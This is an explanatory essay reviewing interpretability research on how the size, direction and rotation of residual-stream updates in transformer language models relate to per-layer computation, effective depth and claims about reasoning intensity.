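# What the Size of Residual Stream Updates Reveals About Computation in Transformers

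## Layer updates and the ways to measure their size

A transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position, and runs those vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds an update to the vector at each position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

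Measuring the length of an update takes one run of the model and no extra training, which makes it an appealing measure. Interpretability researchers have read it as a sign of how much computation a layer does, how hard the input is, or how far the model is from settling on an answer. They disagree about whether length supports any of these readings, and much of the disagreement comes from the arithmetic of a single layer.

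### Inside a pre-norm layer

The idea of a shared stream comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token at the start) and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing itself. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what is already present, so a long update may be a deletion.

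A layer has two parts, called sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions, giving each token a weighted mix of material from itself and from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the whole layer in four lines, where h(l) is the stream on entering layer l:

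```
a(l)   = Attention(Norm(h(l)))
h'(l)  = h(l) + a(l)
m(l)   = MLP(Norm(h'(l)))
h(l+1) = h'(l) + m(l)
```

The layer update is therefore h(l+1) - h(l), which equals a(l) + m(l).

"Norm" in these lines stands for normalisation, and a transformer that normalises the input of each sublayer in this way is a pre-norm transformer. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The older layer normalisation subtracts the mean first. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rescaling step as a mapping onto a sphere whose radius is the square root of the stream's width. A sublayer's input therefore depends on the stream's direction and hardly at all on its length. If the stream doubles in length, its root mean square doubles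 too, and the sublayer receives almost the same input as before. The slight difference arises because implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

The update is added to the stream itself, however, where length does matter. An update of length 30 can noticeably change the direction of a stream vector of length 100, but it barely changes the direction of one of length 1,000. Stream vectors in pre-norm models tend to get longer with depth.

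Although the final state is a plain sum of updates, the updates are not independent. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that every later sublayer computes its output non-linearly from a stream that already contains the earlier updates. Changing one update therefore changes all the later ones. The length of an update measures only what a layer adds directly and excludes the effect of that addition on later updates.

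Pre-norm is the most common arrangement, but not the only one. Early transformers normalised the stream after each addition, which resets its length every time. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 among the open models that normalise each sublayer's output as well as its input, a scheme that *Peri-LN* (2025) writes as x + Norm(MLP(Norm(x))). In those models the learned gain of the second normalisation largely fixes the length of a sublayer's output, so that length reveals less about a particular input. DeepSeek's open model DeepSeek-V4 (2026) keeps several vectors per position and, between layers, multiplies them by a mixing matrix that depends on the input. The difference between one state and the next then includes the effect of the mixing as well as the layer's own output, so the four lines above no longer hold as written.

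### The same arithmetic for every token

The size of a layer's update does not affect how many operations the layer performs, because its matrices have fixed dimensions and multiplying by them takes the same number of operations whatever the result. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the counts per token. For example, the number of operations needed to project the attention result back into the stream is twice the product of the stream's width, the number of attention heads and the size of each head. For a model of width 4,096 with 32 heads of size 128, that is about 34 million operations, whether the resulting vector has length 2 or length 200. Only comparing a token with earlier tokens takes more operations as the text gets longer.

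Most large language models use a fixed amount of computation for every token. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) surveys exceptions that let some tokens exit before the last layer, or that apply a block of layers more times to some tokens than to others. In an ordinary model, "how much a layer computes" has to mean something other than the amount of arithmetic, and people have used it to mean three different things.

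The size of layer updates is an unreliable guide to how many serial steps a transformer uses, meaning operations that must happen one after another because each needs the previous result. Layers run in order, so the number of layers limits how many serial steps can go into predicting one token. But two layers may both make large updates and still amount to a single serial step if the second doesn't use what the first wrote. A small update may carry the one intermediate result that all later steps depend on.

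Moosa and colleagues stress that the difficulty of an input can't be observed token by token in ordinary text, so they use artificial tasks, such as randomly generated arithmetic expressions, where the experimenter sets the complexity. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, use family stories. In a two-hop story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model must supply Elizabeth's relation to Michael. Some of the stories have more than ten hops. Even in these tasks, difficulty doesn't exactly match the number of serial steps required. A model could in principle combine relations in pairs, which would take three rounds for a chain of eight relations, instead of the seven steps needed to work through it link by link.

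A model is confident when its output gives one next token most of the probability. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. How hard a text is to process doesn't determine how confident the model will be. "My neighbour's cat is called" is a simple phrase, but no amount of computation makes the next word predictable. A long multiplication is hard but has one right answer, so a model that works it out correctly should end up nearly certain.

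A finding that update size tracks one of these three quantities says little by itself about the other two.

### Five measures of size

The simplest measure is the absolute norm of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Process then Retrieve* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, averages this norm separately over image tokens and text tokens to show how much each layer changes them. A few positions with massive activations (values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size) can dominate these averages. The paper also reports attention's share, which is the norm of the attention output divided by the sum of the norms of the attention and MLP outputs. Measuring sublayers can give a different picture from measuring the whole layer, because their outputs can cancel. If attention adds five units in some direction and the MLP subtracts the same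 five, each has a share of one half, but the layer's update is zero.

Relative update size is the norm of the update divided by the norm of the stream it is added to. Csordás and colleagues use this ratio for whole layers and for sublayers separately, and Curth and colleagues track the same quantity. The ratio corrects for the stream's norm, so an update of norm 30 has a relative size of 0.3 when the stream's norm is 100 and 0.03 when it is 1,000. It does not measure the update's direction.

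The cosine between a layer's update and the stream measures how their directions compare. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they are opposed. Csordás and colleagues interpret a positive cosine as strengthening features already in the stream, a negative one as erasing them, and zero as writing something new. They caution that models probably store many features in overlapping directions, which makes the cosine harder to interpret, and that when a layer writes new features while also erasing or strengthening old ones, the cosine shows only the erasing or strengthening. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions also nearly always have a cosine close to zero, so a value near zero need not mean that the layer has written anything useful.

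Rotation is the angle between the stream before the update and the stream after it. Since the sublayers of a pre-norm model work from direction, rotation comes closest to describing the change as the next layer receives it. (Not perfectly: the learned gains stretch some coordinates and shrink others, so the angle in the stream and the angle at a sublayer's input can differ.) Write r for the relative size and c for the cosine between update and stream. Setting the stream's length to 1, the update adds rc along the stream and r√(1 - c²) at right angles to it, so the angle θ satisfies

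```
tan θ = r√(1 - c²) / (1 + rc)
```

The last measure is the cosine between consecutive states, cos θ. It carries the same information as the rotation angle θ, but it compresses differences between small angles.

Take several updates, all of relative size 0.3:

| Cosine of update to stream | Rotation | Cosine between consecutive states | Length of stream afterwards (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
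| 0 | 16.7° | 0.958 | 1.04 |
| 0.8 | 8.3° | 0.990 | 1.25 |
| -0.8 | 13.3° | 0.973 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0° | 1.000 | 1.30 |

These four updates have the same relative size, but they rotate the stream by anywhere from zero to about 17 degrees. The updates with cosines 0.8 and -0.8 have the same sideways part, 0.18, but the one with cosine -0.8 rotates the stream further because it also shortens the stream, so the same sideways part produces a larger angle. Relative size does set an upper limit on rotation. An update of relative size 0.3 cannot rotate the stream by more than about 17.5 degrees, and one of 0.03 cannot rotate it by more than about 1.7. A small relative size therefore guarantees a small rotation, but an update with a large relative size can still leave the stream's direction unchanged.

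*Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (He, Zhang and Yan, 2026) found that trained models produce substantial parallel updates. It also tested how much each part of an update matters by rescaling that part in every layer of a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B. Removing the perpendicular part, which turns the stream, raised perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by tens of thousands of points for attention outputs and by millions for MLP outputs. Changing the parallel part did far less damage. Removing it from the attention outputs cut average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent, but the model tolerated rescaling it in the MLP outputs only within a narrow range. The layer equations suggest a reason. A parallel update does not turn the stream when it is added, but it changes the stream's length, which affects how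 far every later update can turn it.

### Predictions read early and layers left out

All five measures describe geometry inside the model. Testing whether they are useful requires relating them to the model's predictions, which researchers commonly do with four tools.

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer, which yields a next-token prediction as if the remaining layers added nothing. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which showed that GPT-2's intermediate predictions often come close to its final output well before the last layer. The architecture doesn't guarantee that these predictions make sense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens produces nothing interpretable before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

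KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probabilities to the second's, weighted by the first. It is zero when the two are equal, and it depends on their order. From (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.37, and in the other direction it is 0.51. KL divergence is not strictly a distance, so adding the divergences at successive layers does not give the total distance travelled.

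Early exit means stopping at an intermediate layer and using the prediction available there, usually to save computation. Layer skipping means running the model without one or more updates, so that h(l+1) = h(l) for each skipped layer and the later layers run on the altered stream.

### Four views of what the size means

Researchers using these tools have reached four positions. Csordás and colleagues treat the relative size of an update as a first measure of how much a layer contributes, and support this with experiments that skip layers. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measure the length of the stream itself instead of the update, and argue that greater length marks more intense reasoning. Sceptics reply that much of the pattern in update sizes comes from norm growth, the lengthening of the stream with depth in pre-norm models, and would appear whatever the layers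 were computing. Others would instead measure how much each layer changes the model's prediction, using the logit lens and KL divergence.

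## The case that update size shows how much each layer contributes

In a pre-norm model, an update much smaller than the residual stream barely changes the input to later layers. This is the main reason to treat an update's relative size as a measure of how much its layer contributes.

Csordás and colleagues apply this reasoning to the question of what extra layers do. Across 132 open models on a public leaderboard, deeper models score better, even after a regression accounts for width, but the returns diminish. Extra layers might let a model combine intermediate results into computations that a shallower model has too few layers to perform, or they might do the same work in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues argue for smaller steps, starting from update size.

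### The drop halfway through Llama 3.1 70B

Most of their results come from running Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. They chose maths because, in earlier work, maths tasks were the most sensitive to disturbances inside the model. Ten problems provide many token positions to average over, but they all come from one kind of text.

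Csordás and colleagues found that the average relative size of the updates stays fairly steady through the first half of the network and then falls sharply near the middle, especially for attention. It rises again in the last few layers. The attention and MLP outputs get longer with depth, but more slowly than the stream does, so a low relative size late in the network doesn't mean a short output.

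Some decline in relative update size was to be expected, because at the start of training all sublayers produce outputs of the same expected norm while the stream keeps lengthening, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) discourages later layers from compensating with larger outputs. But steady lengthening should produce a gradual decline. If every layer added an update of the same length at right angles to everything before it, the relative size after l layers would fall smoothly as 1/√l, to 0.22 after 20 layers, 0.16 after 40 and 0.11 after 79. A defender of the size reading can therefore argue that a sharp fall, steeper for attention than for the MLPs, points to a change in what the layers are doing.

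The cosines between updates and the stream seem to support this. In the first layer the cosine is close to zero, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as the layer gathering context from neighbouring tokens. The cosine is then mostly positive for several layers, which they think refine existing features, and then mostly negative in layers that tend to erase features. Around the middle of the network it abruptly turns positive again, at the same place as the drop in relative size. On this reading, the second half of the network adds less, and what it adds mostly strengthens features already present.

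Csordás and colleagues qualify the labels "erasing" and "strengthening" in two ways. Features probably overlap in direction, and the cosine doesn't show new features written alongside old ones. For example, an update with a cosine of 0.3 counts as strengthening, but only 9 per cent of its squared length lies along the stream. The other 91 per cent is at right angles to the stream and could be entirely new.

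*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared each update with the one just before it and found a more specific kind of erasure. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3, adjacent updates had an average cosine of about -0.2, while updates further apart were mostly at right angles or positively aligned. The pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. It is absent from untrained models and appears during pretraining. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. So part of what looks like the removal of old features may be the removal of material written one layer earlier.

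Two updates of equal length with a cosine of -0.2 add up to a vector about 11 per cent shorter than two updates at right angles would. Adding up the sizes of early layers' updates therefore overstates the size of their combined update. Correcting for this modestly reduces the apparent contribution of the half of the network that scores highest.

### How well the profile carries over

Llama 3.1 8B and 405B show the same sharp drop. Csordás and colleagues report that in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, especially the 14B, later layers' updates hold their relative size better than in Llama. Unlike every other model they examined, Qwen 3 32B uses all its layers, and its early layers contribute less than its late ones. The cosine profiles, however, look consistent across all the Llama and Qwen models. A network can evidently switch from erasing to strengthening without its updates shrinking, so the fact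 that the two changes coincide in Llama 3.1 70B is weaker evidence for a single underlying change than it first appears.

Csordás and colleagues added the OLMo 2 family to the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper. In these models, learned gains largely fix the length of sublayer outputs. They kept their conclusion that the second half of the layers contributes much less than the first.

Curth and colleagues repeated both measurements on their family stories, using models from the Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Llama, Phi, GPT-2 and Pythia families. Most showed the same general trends. Later updates were relatively smaller, and updates were nearly at right angles to the stream in the middle layers, then became increasingly aligned with it. The main exception was Phi-1, where the cosine trend appeared reversed. Their plots omit the first quarter of the layers and the final one, where updates are so much larger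 that they would hide the differences elsewhere.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, also use the change of sign to measure a model's effective depth, which they define as the layer where the cosine, averaged over layers and sublayers, turns from negative to positive. They tested twelve models built on Qwen 2.5, with 28 to 64 layers, on three sets of questions. In 35 of the 36 combinations, the change came between 56 and 75 per cent of the way through the network. The exception was a 7B mathematics model on GSM8K, at 43 per cent. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned models with 28, 48 and 64 layers switched at 75, 69 and 73 per cent. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models have more "ineffective" layers. The regularity is impressive, but calling the layers after the switch ineffective assumes that strengthening existing features achieves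 little.

### Matching a shallow model to a deep one

Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48, to test whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one does not. A small update in one model can't show this. If the larger model used its additional layers for new kinds of computation, the states of those layers should be hard to predict from anything in the smaller model. If it spread the same computation over more layers, each state should be easiest to predict from the smaller model's state at the same relative depth, such as layer 24 of 48 from layer 14 of 28.

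The comparison uses a separately trained linear map for every pair of layers, 1,344 in all. Each map is a matrix that converts one model's stream vector into a guess at the other's. Its score is its relative error, the length of the difference between the guess and the true vector divided by the length of the true vector. The two models must split text into the same tokens. They must also be trained independently, because training one to imitate the other could create a resemblance.

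The errors were lowest along the diagonal, where relative depths match, although some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the 14B model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the 1.5B model than a model that does entirely new computations. They list using only one pair of models as a limitation; training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

Wolfram and Schein (2025) provide strong independent evidence for the diagonal in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They fed 2,048 web texts to each of 24 open models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They then found each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer and counted how many neighbours pairs of layers shared. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B shared seven of the ten.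 Layers at corresponding depths tended to share the most neighbours, and this diagonal pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models. Independently trained models thus seem to pass through much the same sequence of representations, spread over however many layers they have.

However, a diagonal only shows which layer of the small model predicts best, and even the best prediction may miss something. Suppose the 14B model computes an intermediate result that the 1.5B model doesn't, and stores it in a few directions of the residual stream. A linear map that misses this result but gets everything else right will have a low relative error, and the diagonal will still appear. The linear maps therefore share a weakness with update size, since both give most weight to whatever contributes most to a vector's length.

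*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measures the steps themselves, which neither earlier comparison does. It measures how far each layer rotates the stream in Pythia, a family of research models of different depths. The first and last layers rotate the stream by large angles whatever the model's depth. The average rotation across the middle layers falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, so doubling a model's depth cuts that average by about half. This is the best direct evidence that deeper models take smaller steps.

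Liu and colleagues propose that many layers estimate the same transformation, each with its own error, and that the stream averages the estimates. If the layers were instead following one smooth path in finer steps, consecutive updates should point in similar directions, and in Pythia they mostly don't. With L layers, each contributes an error proportional to 1/L. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum is proportional to 1/√L. Near the best possible output, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) grows with the square of this total error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth is proportional to 1/L.

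Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, and found that this part of the loss falls in inverse proportion to depth to the power 1.2 (± 0.3). That is consistent with averaging, but they acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same curve and that different groups of layers may still have different functions. If they are right about averaging, a small update in a middle layer is one of many estimates, each adding little new information, and having more of them improves the model's predictions.

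### From small updates to little computation

The argument from size to computation has three steps:

1. The layer's update is small relative to the stream. Csordás and colleagues measure this.
2. The stream therefore changes direction only slightly, so later layers read almost the same input. This follows mostly from the geometry of a pre-norm model.
3. The layer has therefore done little new computation. This is an assumption.

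Relative size limits how far an update can turn the stream, but the effect on later sublayers also depends on the update's direction. Their matrices can greatly amplify a difference in one direction and shrink a difference in another to almost nothing, so a nearly unchanged input usually, but not always, produces a nearly unchanged output.

Small updates also add up. Forty updates, each a tenth of the stream's starting length and all at right angles to it and to one another, turn it by about 32 degrees. In Wolfram and Schein's ice-climbing example, the ten nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and the ten at layer 30 had no text in common. By layer 30, the model had completely reorganised its representation of that text, however small the individual updates were.

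Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, challenge the assumption more directly. If every layer wrote an update of equal length at right angles to all the others, the states before and after layer 41 would still have a cosine similarity of 0.988, because they have 40 updates in common. Adding each update to the sum of the earlier ones makes neighbouring states highly similar, even when every update is different.

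They make the point with a different definition of effective depth from Hu and colleagues', a single number summarising how similar a model's states are across every distance between layers. It equals the number of layers when the states are unrelated, and 1 when they are all alike. When perfectly distinct updates accumulate in a stream, the value is 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 for any number of layers L. The real models with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30, despite having 32 to 64 layers. A model with no redundancy in its updates would score about the same, so these low scores do not show that nearly all the models' depth was wasted.

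Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below the reference value, mostly by 20 to 44 per cent, and Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to correlated updates. So layers in trained models overlap more than they would if each wrote something distinct, which gives the smaller-steps view some support. Gahtan and colleagues decline to treat this overlap as evidence that the depth is unused.

Csordás and colleagues also use evidence other than size. They introduce the norms as a way "to gain an initial high-level understanding of how much each layer contributes", and call the norms and cosines indicators of "a possible phase change". They then skip layers, read intermediate predictions with the logit lens, and compute a depth score for problems of different difficulty. When skipping layers, they also take the maximum over tokens instead of the average, because a late layer might matter only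 in the rare cases where a deep computation needs it. Such a layer would look small in the size profile, which is an average.

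## The case that larger norms mark harder reasoning

Under Csordás and colleagues' measure, a longer residual stream vector makes every later update count for less. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the longer a token's vector is, the more intensely the model is reasoning at that point. They call this length "representational energy" in a plain-language summary.

Their measure is the norm of the accumulated state h(l), which differs from the size of any one update. With r for an update's relative size and c for its cosine with the stream, as before, the two are linked by

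```
‖h(l+1)‖² = ‖h(l)‖² × (1 + 2rc + r²)
```

A residual stream state has a large norm if earlier updates were large, or if many small ones pointed in the stream's existing direction. If one layer adds a vector and the next removes it, the norm returns to its earlier value. The norm at a given layer therefore reflects the net effect of all the layers before it, and it can't show which of them were responsible.

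The two readings of the residual stream's growing norm conflict over late layers. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B contributes less than the first, while Zhang and colleagues place the most intense reasoning in roughly the last quarter of the network.

### Reasoning features and the late rise

Zhang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to get a measure of reasoning that they could compare with the norm. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a state vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder gives each feature an activation of zero or more, and its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training penalises reconstruction error and total activation, so most features stay at zero for any one token. Researchers hope that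 the active features stand for something recognisable.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, using states from the model's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions across many subjects. The model answered each question twice, once with a written chain of thought and once directly. They averaged each feature's activation over each response and took the features that differed most between the two kinds of response as that layer's "reasoning features". They argue that comparing two answers to the same question holds the meaning fixed and isolates the reasoning.

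In Qwen 3 models from 1.7B to 32B, the top five reasoning features are fairly inactive through the early and middle layers, then become much more active in about the last quarter. The average norm follows the same pattern. In two Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text, both rise only in the final few layers. The norm and the features rise together even though the timing differs between model families, which is some evidence for the theory.

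### A theorem about average states

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem connecting the norm to these features. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The autoencoder's feature directions have length one and are nearly at right angles to one another.
2. The autoencoder rebuilds each state with little error.
3. The average state of a thinking response is a "base" part plus a "reasoning" part, nearly at right angles to each other. The average state of a direct answer is the same base part plus negligible noise.
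4. The features split into two nearly separate groups, one for the base part and one for the reasoning part.

Under these assumptions, the total extra activation of the reasoning features lies between two fixed multiples of

```
√(‖average thinking state‖² - ‖average direct state‖²)
```

The proof relies mainly on Pythagoras' theorem. If the reasoning part is at right angles to the base part, adding it raises the squared length by its own squared length. The rest follows because the sum of k non-negative numbers lies between the square root of the sum of their squares and √k times that root. This range is wide when many features are active. For the 668 reasoning features used in one of the paper's checks, √k is about 26.

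The argument depends heavily on the right angle between the base part and the reasoning part. Zhang and colleagues present it as a modelling choice, supported by neuroscience evidence that human reasoning is largely independent of core language processing, and then test it. In the last quarter of the layers, the base part had a length of about 186, the reasoning part about 117, and the cosine between them was 0.057. The overlap adds about 18 per cent to the reasoning part's contribution to the squared norm, which is tolerable. At layer 5 the cosine was 0.31, which would double the contribution if the lengths were the same as in the last quarter. A cosine of -0.31 would cancel the contribution, so adding the reasoning part would leave the norm unchanged.

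Reconstruction error, which averages 8.7 per cent, is a bigger problem. If that is a fraction of each state's length, the theorem's worst-case allowance for error is about 16,800, which exceeds the difference in squared norm of about 16,100, so the lower bound guarantees nothing. Actual errors may be far from the worst case, so the relationship could still hold, but it would have to be shown by measurement.

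The algebra isn't specific to reasoning, either. The "reasoning part" is whatever the average thinking state contains and the average direct state lacks. The same proof would apply to legal prose and plain prose if the assumptions held for them. If direct answers also had a part of their own, the difference in norms would only show which of the two extra parts had the larger norm.

The theorem also uses the norm of the average state, whereas the plots show the average of the individual norms. Two states of norm 10 at right angles have an average norm of 10, but their average has a norm of only 7.1. A response with more varied tokens could therefore have states with larger norms but an average state with a smaller norm.

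### Correlations across layers and across tokens

Zhang and colleagues report rank correlations for three Qwen 3 models and one Llama model. Across all layers, the norm's correlation with the activation of the reasoning features ranges from 0.84 to 0.88. The correlation between the norm in the last quarter of the layers and the entropy of the model's final output ranges from 0.52 to 0.67.

A rank correlation depends only on how two quantities order the same items. The norm and the feature activations both rise with depth, so they would correlate across layers even if they had nothing else in common. The layer number would probably correlate well with the activations too. In the same comparison, the entropy of predictions read from intermediate layers correlates with the feature activations at -62 to -72. This is expected, since entropy tends to fall as the model approaches its output, and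 it shows how strong the effect of depth can be.

Activations also scale with the state they rebuild, so a vector twice as long needs activations about twice as large. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in their layer plots by dividing each activation by the same features' activation on direct answers. They also retrained the autoencoders with different sizes, sparsity penalties and selection rules, and report that the late rise in the norm persists. This adds little evidence, because the norm comes from the language model and doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

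Depth is less likely to explain the correlation with output entropy, because each generated token has a single final entropy and the comparison has to be made across tokens rather than layers. Zhang and colleagues regard high-entropy tokens as the critical steps of an argument, where several continuations are plausible. But a state with a large norm can also make the output uncertain.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model can lower its confidence by increasing the norm of the residual stream. The last layer of GPT-2 Small contains "entropy neurons" with large output weights, which increase the norm by writing almost entirely into directions that the output matrix doesn't use. The final normalisation then scales down the whole vector, including the parts the output matrix does use, so the probabilities flatten while the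 ranking of tokens hardly changes. The paper also finds such neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in models without the normalisation, switching these neurons off leaves the loss almost unchanged. Entropy neurons in the last layer can't explain correlations in earlier layers, but they show that a large norm can result from lowering confidence in a prediction, with no reasoning involved.

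Even if larger norms were reliably linked to entropy, that would not show that they are linked to difficulty. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a probe on human difficulty ratings and found that the probe's token-by-token readings differ substantially from entropy.

Zhang and colleagues explain the larger norms by how models are trained. In image classifiers, a longer feature vector raises the score of the correct class, so training lengthens it. Tokens that were hard to learn, including many that carry an argument forward, received larger corrections and should have ended up with longer states. This explanation is doubtful for pre-norm transformers, because the final normalisation removes a state's length before the model computes any scores, so lengthening a state does not sharpen the prediction. The image-classifier argument also implies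 that states are long where a model is confident, but long states correlate with uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues answer that both easy tokens and tokens that were hard to learn can have high norms, which makes a high norm harder to interpret.

### What thinking text contains

Comparing responses at the same layer removes the effect of depth. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues find states with larger norms throughout the thinking responses than in the direct ones. In Qwen3-4B, the difference holds at every layer and widens towards the end.

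Thinking responses and direct answers still use different words. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, the tokens with the highest norms are mostly connectives such as "if", "then", "so" and "but", which Zhang and colleagues take as signs that the model is controlling its reasoning. Chains of thought contain many more of these words than direct answers do. If "but" also had a high norm in a recipe or a football report, thinking responses would show the same higher average just because they contain more of these words.

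In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this problem on features chosen by a similar contrast, in models that included the same DeepSeek-trained Llama 8B. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features responded at least weakly, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples, which were ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

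Ma and colleagues tested features one at a time, and they note that reasoning might be spread over many features. The norm would reflect a spread-out signal, but it would also reflect everything else that lengthens a state. Zhang and colleagues accept that a token can have a high norm for reasons unrelated to their reasoning features.

### Shortening the longest states

The most direct evidence comes from an intervention. In the last quarter of the layers, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the longest states by 0.1, and for comparison did the same to an equal share of randomly chosen states. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-14B, in per cent, with 1 per cent of the tokens in each of those layers shortened:

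| Benchmark | No change | Longest states shortened | Random states shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 66.3 | 30.1 | 43.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96.1 | 86.1 | 90.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.8 | 11.4 | 46.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 73.6 | 50.9 | 60.2 |

Shortening the longest states lowers accuracy more than shortening random ones. The gap is much smaller in the Llama 8B model, where GPQA accuracy was 47.6 per cent after shortening the longest 1 per cent of states and 48.6 per cent after shortening a random 1 per cent.

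It is less clear what the intervention removes. Multiplying a state by 0.1 keeps its direction, so the next sublayer receives almost the same input, but every later update is now about ten times as large relative to the state. The damage shows that the model depends on the balance between these states and later updates. It does not necessarily mean that the states' extra length consists of reasoning.

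The damage also goes beyond reasoning. In the paper's worked example, a problem about three friends sharing money, shortening 91 of 2,048 tokens chosen by norm reduced the output to fragments and repeated symbols. Shortening 271 random tokens garbled the text, but the model still reached the right answer. A model that can no longer write sentences may fail a reasoning problem for that reason alone. Measuring prediction error on plain prose under the same treatment would show whether reasoning suffers more than other abilities.

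### Using the norm to improve answers

Zhang and colleagues also developed three methods that use the norm and need no training. Adaptive Layer-wise Reasoning Recursion detects sudden peaks in the norm and runs those states through the same layer again. Endogenous Reasoning State Steering adds an earlier high-norm state that points in a similar direction to the current one. The third method generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest norm-based score.

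The average relative gain across benchmarks is 4.51 per cent, which would raise a score of 60 to about 62.7. On hard tasks such as AIME, it is 9.13 per cent. Recursion raised Qwen3-4B's score from 60 to 70 on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, but only from 95.4 to 95.5 on GSM8K. Steering by the norm raised the same model's AIME 2024 score to 66.7, about the same as steering by autoencoder features (65.0), while steering by entropy lowered it to 56.7. So the norm carries usable information, and it takes much less compute to use than an autoencoder.

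It is harder to tell whether that information concerns reasoning. On NQ-Open, a test of factual recall, all three methods made Qwen3-4B worse, and recursion lowered its score from 28.8 to 25.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. They may be right, but if gains are explained by more reasoning and losses by too much reasoning, neither result can count against the theory.

### Difficulty and the length of the answer

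An appendix compares Qwen3-8B's norms on six benchmarks. At each late layer, the total norm over a response is two to three times as high on AIME and GPQA as on the school maths sets. But the total grows with the number of tokens, so a response three times as long with the same average norm has three times the total. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the total as the amount of reasoning over the whole response. This total can't show that any single step was harder.

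Length also affects the score used to choose between answers. The main text defines this score as a sum of norms over every token, which favours long answers. Elsewhere the paper describes a sum of peak heights over the last third of the tokens, and a count of peaks divided by the number of tokens. The plain sum and the per-token count perform about equally well, so a preference for long answers probably doesn't fully explain the score's performance.

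The ratio of the last layer's norm to the first layer's is less sensitive to length. It is highest for AIME and GPQA and lowest for the two school maths sets. This is the appendix's best evidence on difficulty, but it comes from only six benchmarks, which also differ in many other ways.

The peaks, however, are tallest on the school maths sets, the easiest maths in the comparison. On knowledge questions they are lower but more frequent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that difficulty determines the overall scale of the norm, while the type of task determines the pattern of peaks. If so, a tall peak is a poor sign of a hard problem, although two of the three methods use peaks to decide where to intervene.

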